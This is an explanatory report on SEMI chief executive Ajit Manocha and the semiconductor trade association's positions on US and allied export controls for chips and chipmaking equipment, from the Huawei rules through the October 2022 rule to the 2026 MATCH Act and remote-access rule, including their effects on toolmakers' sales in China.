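# Ajit Manocha and SEMI on Chip Export Controls and the AI Chip Supply Chain

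## Who Ajit Manocha is, what SEMI is and how chip export controls work

Ajit Manocha is the president and chief executive of SEMI, the global trade association for companies in semiconductor design and manufacturing, including equipment and materials suppliers. During his tenure, the United States has moved from tariffs on Chinese goods to limits on which chips and chipmaking machines China may buy. These limits are export controls, which forbid companies to ship certain goods abroad without a government licence. Because they cover the processors that train and run AI systems, Manocha's arguments about them also bear on compute governance, which means using control over AI computing hardware, or knowledge of it, to shape who can develop AI and how.

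Manocha earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Delhi and a master's in physical chemistry at Kansas State University, then joined AT&T Bell Laboratories as a research scientist. He worked on dry etching, which uses reactive gases instead of liquid chemicals to cut patterns into silicon wafers. He received more than a dozen patents on manufacturing processes, according to SEMI's official biography, *Ajit Manocha* (2023). He later ran manufacturing at Philips Semiconductors (now NXP) and worldwide operations at the memory maker Spansion, then became chief executive of GlobalFoundries, which makes chips to other companies' designs. While there, he also chaired the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). By the biography's count, he oversaw more than 20 joint ventures, mergers and acquisitions, including a chipmaking venture with Taiwan's TSMC and a packaging venture in Suzhou, China,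 with Taiwan's ASE. He therefore came to SEMI with long experience of the cross-border business that export controls complicate.

SEMI (2017) announced Manocha's appointment in February 2017, and he succeeded Denny McGuirk on 1 March. EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026), published on 3 December, still lists him as president and chief executive.

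### SEMI's members and its claim to neutrality

Equipment suppliers founded SEMI in 1970. It now has more than 3,000 member companies, runs the SEMICON trade shows, writes technical standards, collects sales data and lobbies governments. The SIA also lobbies in Washington, but mainly for companies that design and sell chips. SEMI's core members supply those companies with machines, wafers, chemicals and packaging. An export ban on etching machines therefore affects SEMI members' products, unlike a ban on AI processors, which affects those of SIA members. The memberships overlap (Intel has a seat on one of SEMI's boards), but this difference explains why SEMI's statements on export controls deal mostly with equipment and materials.

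SEMI's members elect the 18 voting directors of its International Board for three-year terms, with a limit of five terms (SEMI, 2025). Tien Wu, the chief executive of ASE, has chaired the board since June 2025 (SEMI, 2025). SEMI's list of directors includes the heads of two large toolmakers, Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Li Zheng, chief executive of the Chinese packaging company JCET. Although SEMI has its head office in California, only three of the 18 directors come from companies headquartered in the United States. Six come from Japanese companies, three from Taiwanese, three from South Korean, two from European and one from a Chinese company.

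SEMI has a second body, the Board of Industry Leaders. SEMI's profile *Meet Ajit* lists its creation among Manocha's achievements and gives its purpose as widening governance and vetting priorities with the broader supply chain. SEMI's roster for the board includes executives from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Google.

SEMI develops its policy positions through member committees. ESD Alliance (2026), SEMI's affiliate for makers of chip-design software, described the process in slides for a June webinar. A Trade and Export Controls Committee meets monthly to agree on a common position, which SEMI's staff present to officials in letters, regulatory comments and meetings. In March 2026, 85 industry representatives met with 120 congressional offices in Washington and with officials of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that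 writes and enforces export controls. SEMI's priorities for the year included "narrowly tailored, multilateral export controls". A letter signed by Manocha is therefore likely to state a position that companies in several rival countries could accept, and it is weak evidence of his personal views.

Manocha told The Washington Times (2023) that SEMI, which has both Chinese and US members, is neutral in the contest over chips. He said that members must comply with international trade rules, and that beyond this SEMI's role is "to bring industry to policymakers". SEMI plausibly treats its members alike whatever their home country, but that doesn't make it neutral about whether governments should restrict sales, because its members have a great deal of money at stake.

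China is the largest market for chipmaking equipment, the machines that print, etch, deposit, inspect and test chips. Chipmakers worldwide spent $135.1 billion on this equipment in 2025, and SEMI (2026) attributed $49.3 billion of that, or 36%, to China. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, uses sales data obtained from the five leading toolmakers: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron. It puts their combined 2024 revenue from China at $38 billion, which was 39% of their total and 66% more than in 2022. According to TrendForce, the committee found that China accounted for 44% of sales at Tokyo Electron, 42% at Lam, 41% at KLA and 36% each at ASML and Applied Materials. The committee wants much tighter controls, but its figures come from the companies. All five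 companies have executives on one or both of SEMI's boards.

The toolmakers might lose less without China than those percentages suggest. The committee quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said that if China were shut out of growth, fabs (factories that make chips) would go up elsewhere after "a temporary hiccup". Rick Wallace, the head of KLA, made a similar point about customers moving their investment. Both were talking about the long run, and a company can lose a lot of orders in the meantime. The members' interests also differ. Tokyo Electron competes with all three American toolmakers, so it may gain orders if a rule binds only US companies but will lose sales if the rule binds everyone. Staying neutral between members gives SEMI a reason to ask for controls that are few and the same for all.

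### The Japan–South Korea dispute

SEMI has acted as a go-between in at least one dispute over export controls, between Japan and South Korea. On 1 July 2019 Japan's trade ministry announced it would take South Korea off its "white list" of trusted trading partners. It also began to require a separate licence for each export to South Korea of three chemicals: fluorinated polyimide, photoresist and hydrogen fluoride. Until then exporters had been able to use bulk licences that covered many shipments. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern, and chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers. The ministry said it was managing its control system properly and did not intend to punish anyone.

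The Washington Times wrongly dates the episode to 2018. SEMI's *export controls*, a page of staff posts, gives the day but not the year. Its account of the episode appears between a post about seminars in autumn 2018 and one about a presidential tweet of February 2020.

According to that account, SEMI consulted its International Board and formed a team of member companies and its own regional presidents from both countries. It then told officials on each side that any escalation would hurt the chip industry most. Manocha said at the time that SEMI was encouraging the two governments "to resolve their differences". Four years later, he told The Washington Times that he had advised South Korea not to retaliate and had advised Japan on how to minimise the impact. "The result was we got the export control process down to 30 days," he added. The newspaper reported that South Korean chip output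 did not suffer.

The 30-day figure and SEMI's part in bringing it about both rest on Manocha's word. SEMI's 2019 post gives some reason for caution about SEMI's role, because member companies were already reporting assurances from the Japanese government that trade would continue and licence approvals would see little disruption. Japan may have intended to grant the licences anyway. The dispute also suited mediation, because both governments had an interest in the chemicals reaching the fabs and the open question was how much paperwork to require. US controls on China aim to stop certain shipments altogether, which leaves a mediator much less room to negotiate.

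### How an AI chip comes to be made

Three chemicals could alarm a whole industry because each step in making a chip depends on a few suppliers. An AI chip starts as a design, and American companies lead at this stage. Nvidia and AMD design processors but own no fabs. Their engineers use specialised design software from suppliers such as Cadence, which is also American.

The House committee estimates that the five large toolmakers hold 80–85% of the market for chipmaking equipment, which puts the United States, Japan and the Netherlands in the lead. ASML alone has about 83% of the market for lithography, the step in which light projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. They depend on lenses and mirrors from one German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, and ASML has told investors that it would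 effectively have to cease business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long. Japan is the lead supplier of the advanced chemicals that fabs use.

In the fab, machines repeatedly lay down thin films, print patterns on them, etch away unwanted material and inspect the result. Taiwan and South Korea dominate this step for advanced chips, while China leads in the mass production of older, "legacy" chips. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. South Korean companies lead in making this memory. Packaging plants across the Indo-Pacific, including ASE's, then join the processor and memory into one unit. Manocha told The Washington Times that a chip travels 20,000 miles from start to finish, and that "if one country sneezes, it causes a chain of disruption".

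He meant this as a warning, but a government that wants to keep advanced AI chips from a rival can use the same concentration, because controlling one step can be enough to hold up the finished product.

### How a US export control works

The US rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. For any shipment, an exporter has to determine whether US law covers the item and, if so, whether it needs a licence for that destination, use and buyer.

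The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list on which each entry has a code. For instance, 3B001 covers certain chipmaking machines. The code and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence. An item that is not on the list may still need one because of its use, for example in a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, or because of its buyer. The best-known list of buyers is the Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence.

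Exports that require a licence may still be allowed. BIS can announce that it will presume denial or decide case by case. The case of SMIC, China's largest maker of chips to other companies' designs, shows how much this choice matters. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for the most advanced production, at 10 nanometres and below. (The nanometre figure is a rough industry label for how advanced a chip is, with smaller figures meaning more advanced chips.) Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. According to the House committee, BIS approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without a decision, while another 32 were still pending.

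US export controls apply to everything in the United States and to all US-origin goods wherever they are. Two further rules extend the controls to goods made abroad.

Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made item falls under US law if controlled US-origin content makes up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea, and generally 25% for the rest. If a foreign machine worth $10 million contains $2 million of controlled American parts, the share is 20%, so under the general thresholds US law covers a sale to Iran but not to China. In October 2023 BIS lowered the threshold to 0% for certain lithography equipment, so any controlled American content was enough. That brought the NXT:1980i, a machine that ASML builds in the Netherlands, under US law when the buyer was one of a small set of advanced Chinese fabs.

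The foreign direct product rule covers certain foreign goods that are the direct product of US technology or software, or that come from a plant or machine that is itself such a product. The rule can apply even if the goods contain no American parts.

Suppose a company in Malaysia builds an etching machine for a fab in China, using no American parts. The *de minimis* rule, which counts American content, would not cover it. But the machine runs on control chips, and the fab that made those chips almost certainly used American equipment. The House committee argues that this is enough for the foreign direct product rule to apply to any foreign-made chipmaking machine. In December 2024 BIS extended that rule to a range of machines from countries including Malaysia, South Korea and Israel. If the etching machine is of a type used only for advanced chips, its maker needs a US licence to ship it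 anywhere in China. If it is a general-purpose type, whether the maker needs a licence can depend on the buyer.

This extension doesn't apply if the same machine comes from Japan. BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Those two have issued similar China-wide controls on advanced tools under their own laws, but their restrictions on particular buyers are looser than the American ones.

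Much of SEMI's case depends on which other countries impose a given control. A unilateral control is one that a single country imposes without matching restrictions in other producing countries, as the United States did with its chip rules of October 2022. A multilateral control is one that all the major producing countries adopt, traditionally through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so agreement on new controls has become hard to reach. A plurilateral control avoids this problem because it needs agreement only among a small group of key producing countries. The United States and some of its allies adopted such controls in September 2024 on items including advanced chipmaking equipment and quantum technology.

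The practical difference between the three is foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer can get a comparable product from a supplier the control doesn't cover. If only the United States restricts an etching machine and Tokyo Electron sells an equally good one, a Chinese fab can buy the Japanese machine.

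## The case against unilateral controls, from the 2020 letter to the October 2022 rule

Foreign availability became central to SEMI's argument in early 2020, when the US Commerce Department was drafting rules against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. One proposal would have widened the foreign direct product rule to require a licence for any fab in the world that used American machines or technology to make chips for Huawei. The other would have changed the *de minimis* rule to require a licence for foreign-made chips going to Huawei even if they contained very little American content.

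On 18 February President Trump tweeted that the United States must not become a difficult place to buy from, and complained of the "always used National Security excuse". Manocha wrote to thank him. In a 3 March post for SEMI (2020), Joe Pasetti, SEMI's vice president for global public policy, wrote that Manocha had sent the letter that week, so it probably dates from the first days of March. Manocha warned Trump that the proposals would confuse supply chains, reduce investment in new capacity and lead to the "design-out" of American technology. A company designs out a supplier when it re-engineers a product or production line to do without that supplier's parts.

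### The $21 billion estimate

Pasetti concluded that over $21 billion in US sales "could be affected". He based this on a forecast of about $53 billion in chipmaking equipment sales outside the United States in 2020 and US toolmakers' roughly 40% share of the market. He left out American fabs because the proposals directly affected only foreign ones.

That is the value of everything American toolmakers could expect to sell to foreign fabs in a year, so it measures sales exposed to the rules and is not a forecast of lost sales. The toolmakers would have lost the full amount only if they had lost every foreign customer, including fabs that had never made a chip for Huawei. A fab that did supply Huawei could have applied for a licence, given up Huawei's orders, or taken the American machines off the lines that served Huawei. The last option would have hurt the toolmakers most, and Pasetti did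 not estimate how many fabs would choose it. If foreign fabs had moved a tenth of their American purchases to other suppliers, the loss would have been about $2.1 billion a year. But his figure leaves out foreign toolmakers whose machines contain American parts, and he expected the rules to affect some of them too.

Commerce issued a first set of Huawei regulations on 15 May 2020 and expanded them on 17 August. A week later, SEMI (2020) reported that the May version had already led to $17 million in lost sales of US-origin items to firms unrelated to Huawei. That is less than 0.1% of the $21 billion. The comparison is rough, because the $17 million covers only about two months under rules that SEMI itself called relatively narrow, and fabs choose their equipment long in advance. The losses suggest that some buyers with no connection to Huawei were avoiding American tools as a precaution,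 though still on a very small scale.

### Manocha's letter to Gina Raimondo

Manocha made the argument more fully in January 2021, in a letter to Gina Raimondo, President Biden's nominee for commerce secretary. He accepted that export controls are powerful tools of national security, but he objected to controls that the United States imposes alone on goods that buyers can get elsewhere.

SEMI's argument rests on two premises: rival suppliers exist, and buyers switch to them. The letter included charts of the major types of chipmaking equipment and materials in an appendix, and SEMI found competitive alternatives from outside the United States for nearly all of them, according to a summary by Kimberly Ekmark, SEMI's director of public policy. On switching, Manocha wrote that foreign competitors were increasingly marketing their goods as "free from US export controls", the Taipei Times reported.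 This marketing shows that rivals saw an opening, but it doesn't show how many customers they won.

In Manocha's account, the switch becomes permanent as customers design out American technology, and foreign competitors grow stronger. American companies lose revenue that would have paid for research, a point SEMI had made in its August statement. According to eeNews Europe, Manocha also argued that once American items are gone from a production line, the US government loses insight into what foreign products can do and what their makers plan. This is plausible, since suppliers learn a good deal about their customers' plans and officials learn some of it from licence applications. Manocha warned of retaliation too, pointing to a recent order by China's commerce ministry to counteract foreign laws that reach into China.

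Manocha asked Raimondo for a formal review of recent rules, with no further unilateral controls in the meantime. He wanted Commerce to clear its backlog of licence applications, because a long delay has the same effect as a refusal. He also wanted it to correct the August 2020 Huawei rule, which had unintentionally covered some foreign-made production and test equipment. For the longer term, SEMI proposed a plurilateral regime for chip technology and suggested Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom as partners.

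eeNews Europe also reported that SEMI wanted to get rid of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS writes its rules. Ekmark's summary contains no such demand, and SEMI had relied on that law only two months before. In comments to BIS in November 2020, SEMI cited the law's requirement to consider foreign availability and the effect of controls on US technological leadership. It argued on that basis that most chipmaking equipment and materials should stay out of a planned new category of controlled "foundational" technologies.

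### Most of the rivals are in allied countries

If a Chinese fab could not buy an American machine in 2021, its best alternative was usually Japanese or European. The foreign availability argument against unilateral US controls therefore also supports joint controls by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. SEMI accepted this when it proposed a plurilateral regime.

Joint controls would still cause some of the harms Manocha listed. American and Japanese toolmakers would face the same restrictions, but both would lose Chinese revenue and have less to spend on research. His argument about research spending is therefore partly an argument against any broad control on sales to China, whoever imposes it. Joint controls would also leave Chinese toolmakers as the only suppliers free to sell the restricted machines, which would give Chinese fabs an even stronger reason to help those toolmakers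 improve.

Timing is a harder problem for SEMI's position. Negotiations with allies take months or years, and buyers who expect a ban can stock up in the meantime. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could before the October 2022 rule, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A government that waits for its allies may get a well-designed control only after the machines have shipped.

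### Should the United States sell chips but withhold machines?

In early 2021 Martijn Rasser, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, spoke at SEMI's online Industry Strategy Symposium. He agreed with SEMI that unilateral controls gave foreign companies a reason to design out American content, and that bans on chip sales were pushing China to make its own. He proposed that the United States and its allies instead keep selling chips to China but jointly restrict the equipment for making them. China would then remain dependent on foreign chips, which Rasser regarded as a strategic advantage.

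This would have suited chip designers and put the whole cost on SEMI's core members. Pasetti responded in a later interview with the trade publication 3D InCites. He said people who favour chip sales argue that American companies need the revenue, that a ban speeds up China's efforts to replace them, and that sales keep China dependent. He said all three arguments also apply to toolmakers, and asked why, if dependence is an advantage, Washington should not want China to rely on American machines too.

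Pasetti was right about revenue and largely right about the push towards Chinese substitutes. But AI chips and chipmaking machines differ more than he allowed in how they affect China's dependence. A company that buys AI processors has to come back for the next generation, whereas a fab that buys an etching machine can use it to make chips for years. Selling the machine keeps China dependent on toolmakers for spare parts and service, but it makes China less dependent on foreign chips, and Rasser cared most about the chips. Pasetti's demand for consistency was also risky for his own side, because a government can treat chips and machines alike by restricting both.

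Pasetti also argued that further measures that cut global capacity could worsen the chip shortage carmakers were facing by the time of the interview. SEMI had warned Commerce in September 2020, before anyone was discussing a shortage of chips for cars, that putting SMIC on the Entity List could disrupt chip production. Doyle Edwards of the materials company Brewer Science, who sat on SEMI's export control subcommittee, was friendlier to Rasser. He said, "If you try to go it alone, you'll be alone," and backed Rasser's call to work with allies.

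### What the October 2022 rule restricted

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted exports of both chips and chipmaking machines, before any ally had agreed to follow. Thea Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, explained the rule to exporters and justified it largely by the military uses of AI. The United States had previously tried to stay a certain distance ahead of its competitors in chips, but would now try to keep as large a lead as possible.

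The rule's chip controls covered processors that could perform more than 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Data-transfer speed matters for AI because developers train large models on many processors at once. BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to these chips, so the controls covered them even when they were made in Taiwan, as most were. BIS put separate limits on items for Chinese supercomputers.

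SEMI's members were more concerned with the restrictions on chipmaking:

- Exporters needed a licence to send 11 listed types of advanced equipment to anyone in China.
- They needed a licence to send any item under US law, however ordinary, to a Chinese fab that made advanced chips. For processors and other logic chips this meant 16 or 14 nanometres and below, with modern three-dimensional transistors. For DRAM, the working memory of a computer, it meant 18 nanometres or less, and for NAND flash storage 128 layers or more.
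- They needed a licence to supply Chinese companies with parts for building their own chipmaking equipment.
- American citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to service or support an advanced Chinese fab, even if the goods involved were foreign.

CSIS illustrates the second restriction with SMIC, which ran both advanced and older fabs. SMIC could expect to be refused all American equipment for its 14-nanometre fabs, but could keep buying general-purpose machines, though not the 11 listed types, for its 28-nanometre fabs. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs and decided case by case for fabs in China owned by American or allied companies. Kendler promised that BIS would consider foreign availability when it reviewed applications, and acknowledged that multilateral controls work better than unilateral ones.

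The rule left the gap that Manocha had warned about. BIS did not generally extend the foreign direct product rule to equipment for advanced Chinese fabs. A Japanese toolmaker whose machines had little American content could still supply a fab that Lam Research could not, and send Japanese engineers to maintain the machines.

### Could China have bought the tools elsewhere?

Kendler told exporters that the listed tools were produced only in the United States, and CSIS found no foreign substitutes for the 11 types. SEMI's January 2021 charts had shown alternatives for nearly everything. Both can be true, because SEMI was comparing major types of equipment while BIS was listing narrow capabilities. A foreign company may sell deposition machines, which lay down thin films, without selling one that can do a particular job on the most advanced chips.

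Some exporters still disputed the list. One told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that an entry on machines for depositing cobalt or tungsten covered tools that foreign companies also sold, and that fabs had used tungsten deposition for older chips for more than two decades. BIS rewrote the entry in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) to specify which tungsten processes it meant. It did not say whether the commenter was right about foreign supply, but the change suggests that the first draft was too broad.

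CSIS supported the rule but expected the American monopolies to weaken if allies did not adopt similar controls. Dutch and Japanese companies had avoided these product lines because entering them would cost billions of dollars in research for a small share of the market. With the Americans shut out of China, that investment might become profitable. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. These estimates are rough, but they show that CSIS shared Manocha's view of where a lasting unilateral control would lead.

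They disagreed with Manocha about whether the United States should act before its allies. In late January 2023, less than four months after the rule, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with Washington to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and to keep their companies from filling the gap the Americans had left. CSIS argued that going first had shown the allies that the United States would bear costs of its own. No one can know whether patient negotiation would have produced the same result. Manocha's letter had treated unilateral and joint controls mainly as alternatives, but the first can evidently be a step towards the second.

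### SEMI's filing on the rule

SEMI submitted its comments on the rule to BIS on 31 January 2023, within days of the allied deal. Freifeld (2023) reported them for Reuters, in *Dutch, Japanese curbs on chip equipment to China*, as a warning that the allies' measures might be too weak. SEMI welcomed the deal but expected Japan and the Netherlands to restrict only specific tools. It wrote that such restrictions would be "largely ineffective" unless the two countries also restricted supplies of every kind to advanced Chinese fabs and stopped their engineers from supporting those fabs. If the allies would not go that far, SEMI wanted the United States to license more equipment for Chinese customers without military ties, taking foreign availability into account.

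According to the filing, American toolmakers had been losing share in China for two years as customers prepared for new controls, and some had reportedly seen a 20% decline in recent months. The figure is weak evidence for the industry as a whole because it describes only some companies, and Freifeld's report does not make clear whether they lost a fifth of their share or 20 percentage points. SEMI's prediction about the allies proved more reliable, since Japan and the Netherlands later controlled advanced tools but kept looser restrictions on particular buyers.

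The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) had asked BIS for almost the same thing on 13 January. It urged BIS to persuade allies to adopt matching controls on advanced fabs and, failing that, to license American items for civilian use wherever foreign companies offered comparable substitutes. It noted that Dutch and Japanese law already allowed such controls, and that the 2018 act obliges the president to seek other governments' cooperation. It did not consider the foreign direct product rule a lasting solution, because the rule does not apply to companies that stop using American technology, some of which "can be replaced overnight".

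The request was more awkward for SEMI than for the SIA, because SEMI has Japanese and Chinese members as well as American ones. The SIA's American members had nothing to lose from tighter Japanese rules on Japanese toolmakers. Reuters reported that SEMI was warning the US government that Japan's controls on sales to Chinese fabs might not go far enough.

On 3 February, three days after the date of the filing, SEMI published a statement by John Cooney, its vice president for global advocacy. Cooney (2023) wrote in *SEMI Focus on Public Policy* that free trade is SEMI's cornerstone and that SEMI is "country neutral". He said governments often ask SEMI what companies think, and he described the filing as the "conveyance of observations and opinions" in answer to such a request. He said it was not a "deviation or reversal" from SEMI's belief in free trade and cooperation across borders.

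The filing fits what SEMI had been saying since 2020. Manocha had asked Raimondo for controls that all the main producing countries share, and the trade principles that SEMI issued in 2018 include respect for national security alongside open markets. The filing fits Cooney's description less well. SEMI offered BIS two ways to put American companies on an equal footing with their rivals, which were to grant more American licences or to extend the American restrictions to Japan and the Netherlands. Only the first would have meant freer trade. SEMI also did more than pass on opinions, since it recommended particular measures and said what should happen if the allies refused. Both documents are based on equal treatment of competitors, which is compatible with free trade but also with a strict embargo that everyone observes.

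There is no known comment by Manocha on the October 2022 rule itself. The closest is a 2023 interview in Penang, Malaysia, reported in TechHQ's *Semiconductor nationalism is not necessarily a bad thing, says SEMI CEO*. He called SEMI "pro-global supply chain, pro-industry, and pro-multilateral policies" and said that tensions between the United States and China were changing the industry, but did not mention the rule. Fierce Electronics' *How chip executives react to US trade sanctions on China* found that most American chip executives also stayed silent or spoke in generalities, and that three chief executives would talk only anonymously. But Jodi Shelton, who ran the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an association with SMIC on its board, called decoupling from China a dangerous idea and asked whether it might strengthen the Chinese companies that Washington wanted to hold back.

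## Later controls, their effects and what they mean for governing AI

BIS revised the October 2022 rule repeatedly over the next two years, and SEMI never again responded in as much detail as in its January 2023 filing.

### From the October 2023 rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

The October 2023 revision broadened the definition of a restricted AI chip and extended licence requirements to countries other than China, according to ESD Alliance's webinar slides. It also changed the *de minimis* rule, bringing one of ASML's lithography machines under US law. SEMI (2023) published an unsigned two-sentence statement the same day. In it, SEMI acknowledged that a strong American chip sector was central to the government's security aims, cited "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" and promised to keep evaluating the consequences. It neither opposed the rule nor asked for changes. SEMI may have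 struggled to say more because the lithography change cost ASML sales but also answered SEMI's own complaint that allied companies could supply fabs that American companies could not.

SEMI Europe, the association's European branch, was blunter. In a paper covered by Evertiq's *SEMI Europe advises against export controls*, it urged the EU to treat controls as "a last resort for cases with genuine concerns for national security". It warned that heavy-handed measures could undermine the European Chips Act, a 2023 law to strengthen chip production in Europe. It also wanted the EU to speak with a common voice, which would make it harder for Washington to negotiate with the Netherlands alone, as it had in January 2023. SEMI's advice evidently depends a good deal on which government it is addressing, since that same month it had warned BIS that Dutch restrictions might be too weak.

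The plurilateral controls of September 2024 came closest to what Manocha had recommended to Raimondo. They covered chipmaking equipment, quantum technology, industrial 3D printing and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the newest transistor design for advanced chips.

Three months later the United States went further on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tools and high-bandwidth memory, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also extended the foreign direct product rule. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that BIS did this because American and allied companies had been using overseas subsidiaries to supply listed Chinese fabs that the parent companies could not supply themselves. Chris McGuire worked on export controls at the White House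 and the State Department before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

On its policy page *Trade & Export Control*, SEMI criticises recent regulations that expand unilateral controls over "most semiconductor equipment and design software", but does not name the regulations. It also asks governments to let companies comment before new rules take effect.

The main complaint was again about procedure in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, on terms that varied by tier of country. It also covered some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. SEMI and five other business groups, including the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC) and the SIA, wrote to President Biden on the day BIS published it. In the text posted by NFTC (2025), they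 objected that BIS had not gathered data from the public or consulted industry and academia. NFTC's *Leading Industry Associations Call on Administration to Cease Publication* quotes them calling the rush "an unprecedented abandonment of time-honored regulatory norms".

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) had more at stake than SEMI, because the rule mainly affected companies that sell chips. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), its chief executive, John Neuffer, said the group was "deeply disappointed". On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. As of June 2026, the rule had not been formally rescinded.

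### New bills and a new rule in 2026

The regular updates stopped under President Trump. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written in spring 2026, found no substantive change to the chip and equipment controls since December 2024. Officials argued instead about whether Nvidia could sell China its H20 and then its H200 processors.

SEMI (2026) published its American policy strategy, *Securing the Semiconductor Supply Chain to Enable American AI Leadership*, in January. The title is an odd choice for an association that calls itself country neutral. In the press release, Manocha called the industry "vital to every facet of the modern economy", from AI to national security. The strategy repeated the call for narrow, multilateral export controls, and the members who visited Congress in March also asked for more transparent licensing.

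SEMI linked its members' products to AI more directly in a response to the American AI Exports Program, a government scheme to promote AI exports. It asked officials to recognise chipmaking technology and older types of chips as foundations of the "AI technology stack". This description is reasonable, but it also supports the case for tighter export controls, because chipmaking machines that count as AI technology when the government decides what to support also count when it decides what to withhold from China. McGuire likewise calls equipment "the foundation of the entire advanced technology stack", and concludes that the United States should restrict it more.

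Congress was moving toward Manocha's position. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced 22 bills, many of them unanimously. SEMI's members have the most at stake in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which lawmakers introduced that month. The original bill would ban exports to China of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet, and restrict five Chinese chip companies by statute, leaving Commerce less discretion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt comparable controls on equipment and servicing. If they did not, Commerce would have to extend American controls to their equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

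The MATCH Act pursues much of what SEMI asked for in its January 2023 filing, but it would threaten allies whom SEMI wanted Washington to persuade. Because the Act would help Lam and Applied Materials compete by restricting ASML and Tokyo Electron, SEMI can hardly support or oppose it without taking sides between its members.

On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the MATCH Act went "way too far", as Stan (2026) reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. His first priority was to get the Act out of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. If the Act passes, he plans to ask the US administration not to enforce it.

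*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers had moved in July to put three export-control measures into the defence bill, and that China objected. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described his approval as the last the package needed. One of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia selling its Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months. Washington still allows sales of the H200, which is one generation older, case by case. When Faisal wrote on 4 December, Congress had not yet released the bill's final text.

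The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), meanwhile, had turned to chips that Chinese companies use remotely without importing them. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

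The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those to qualifying American-owned buyers. It repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. BIS put the rule into force on 19 November and invited comments for the following 60 days, whereas SEMI wants comments to come before a rule takes effect.

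### Did the controls hurt American toolmakers?

Manocha warned in 2021 that American companies would lose Chinese business to foreign rivals. Gregory Allen's late 2024 study for CSIS, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, compares such warnings with company accounts and trade data. The combined revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate.

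This counts against the simplest version of Manocha's prediction, but some of the growth came from Chinese fabs buying early because they expected tighter rules. The heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors in July 2024 that Chinese customers would probably cut purchases while they absorbed the equipment they already had. For example, McGuire says China bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines, the most capable deep-ultraviolet type, in 2024, up from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Even so, China remained the largest market for equipment in 2025.

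SEMI's prediction was more accurate on market share. McGuire cites the House committee's finding that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers whom American toolmakers could not freely supply. The two companies' total revenue from China rose by only 50%, so the share coming from those customers at least doubled. American toolmakers could therefore lose particular customers to their rivals, as SEMI had predicted, even while selling more in China each year.

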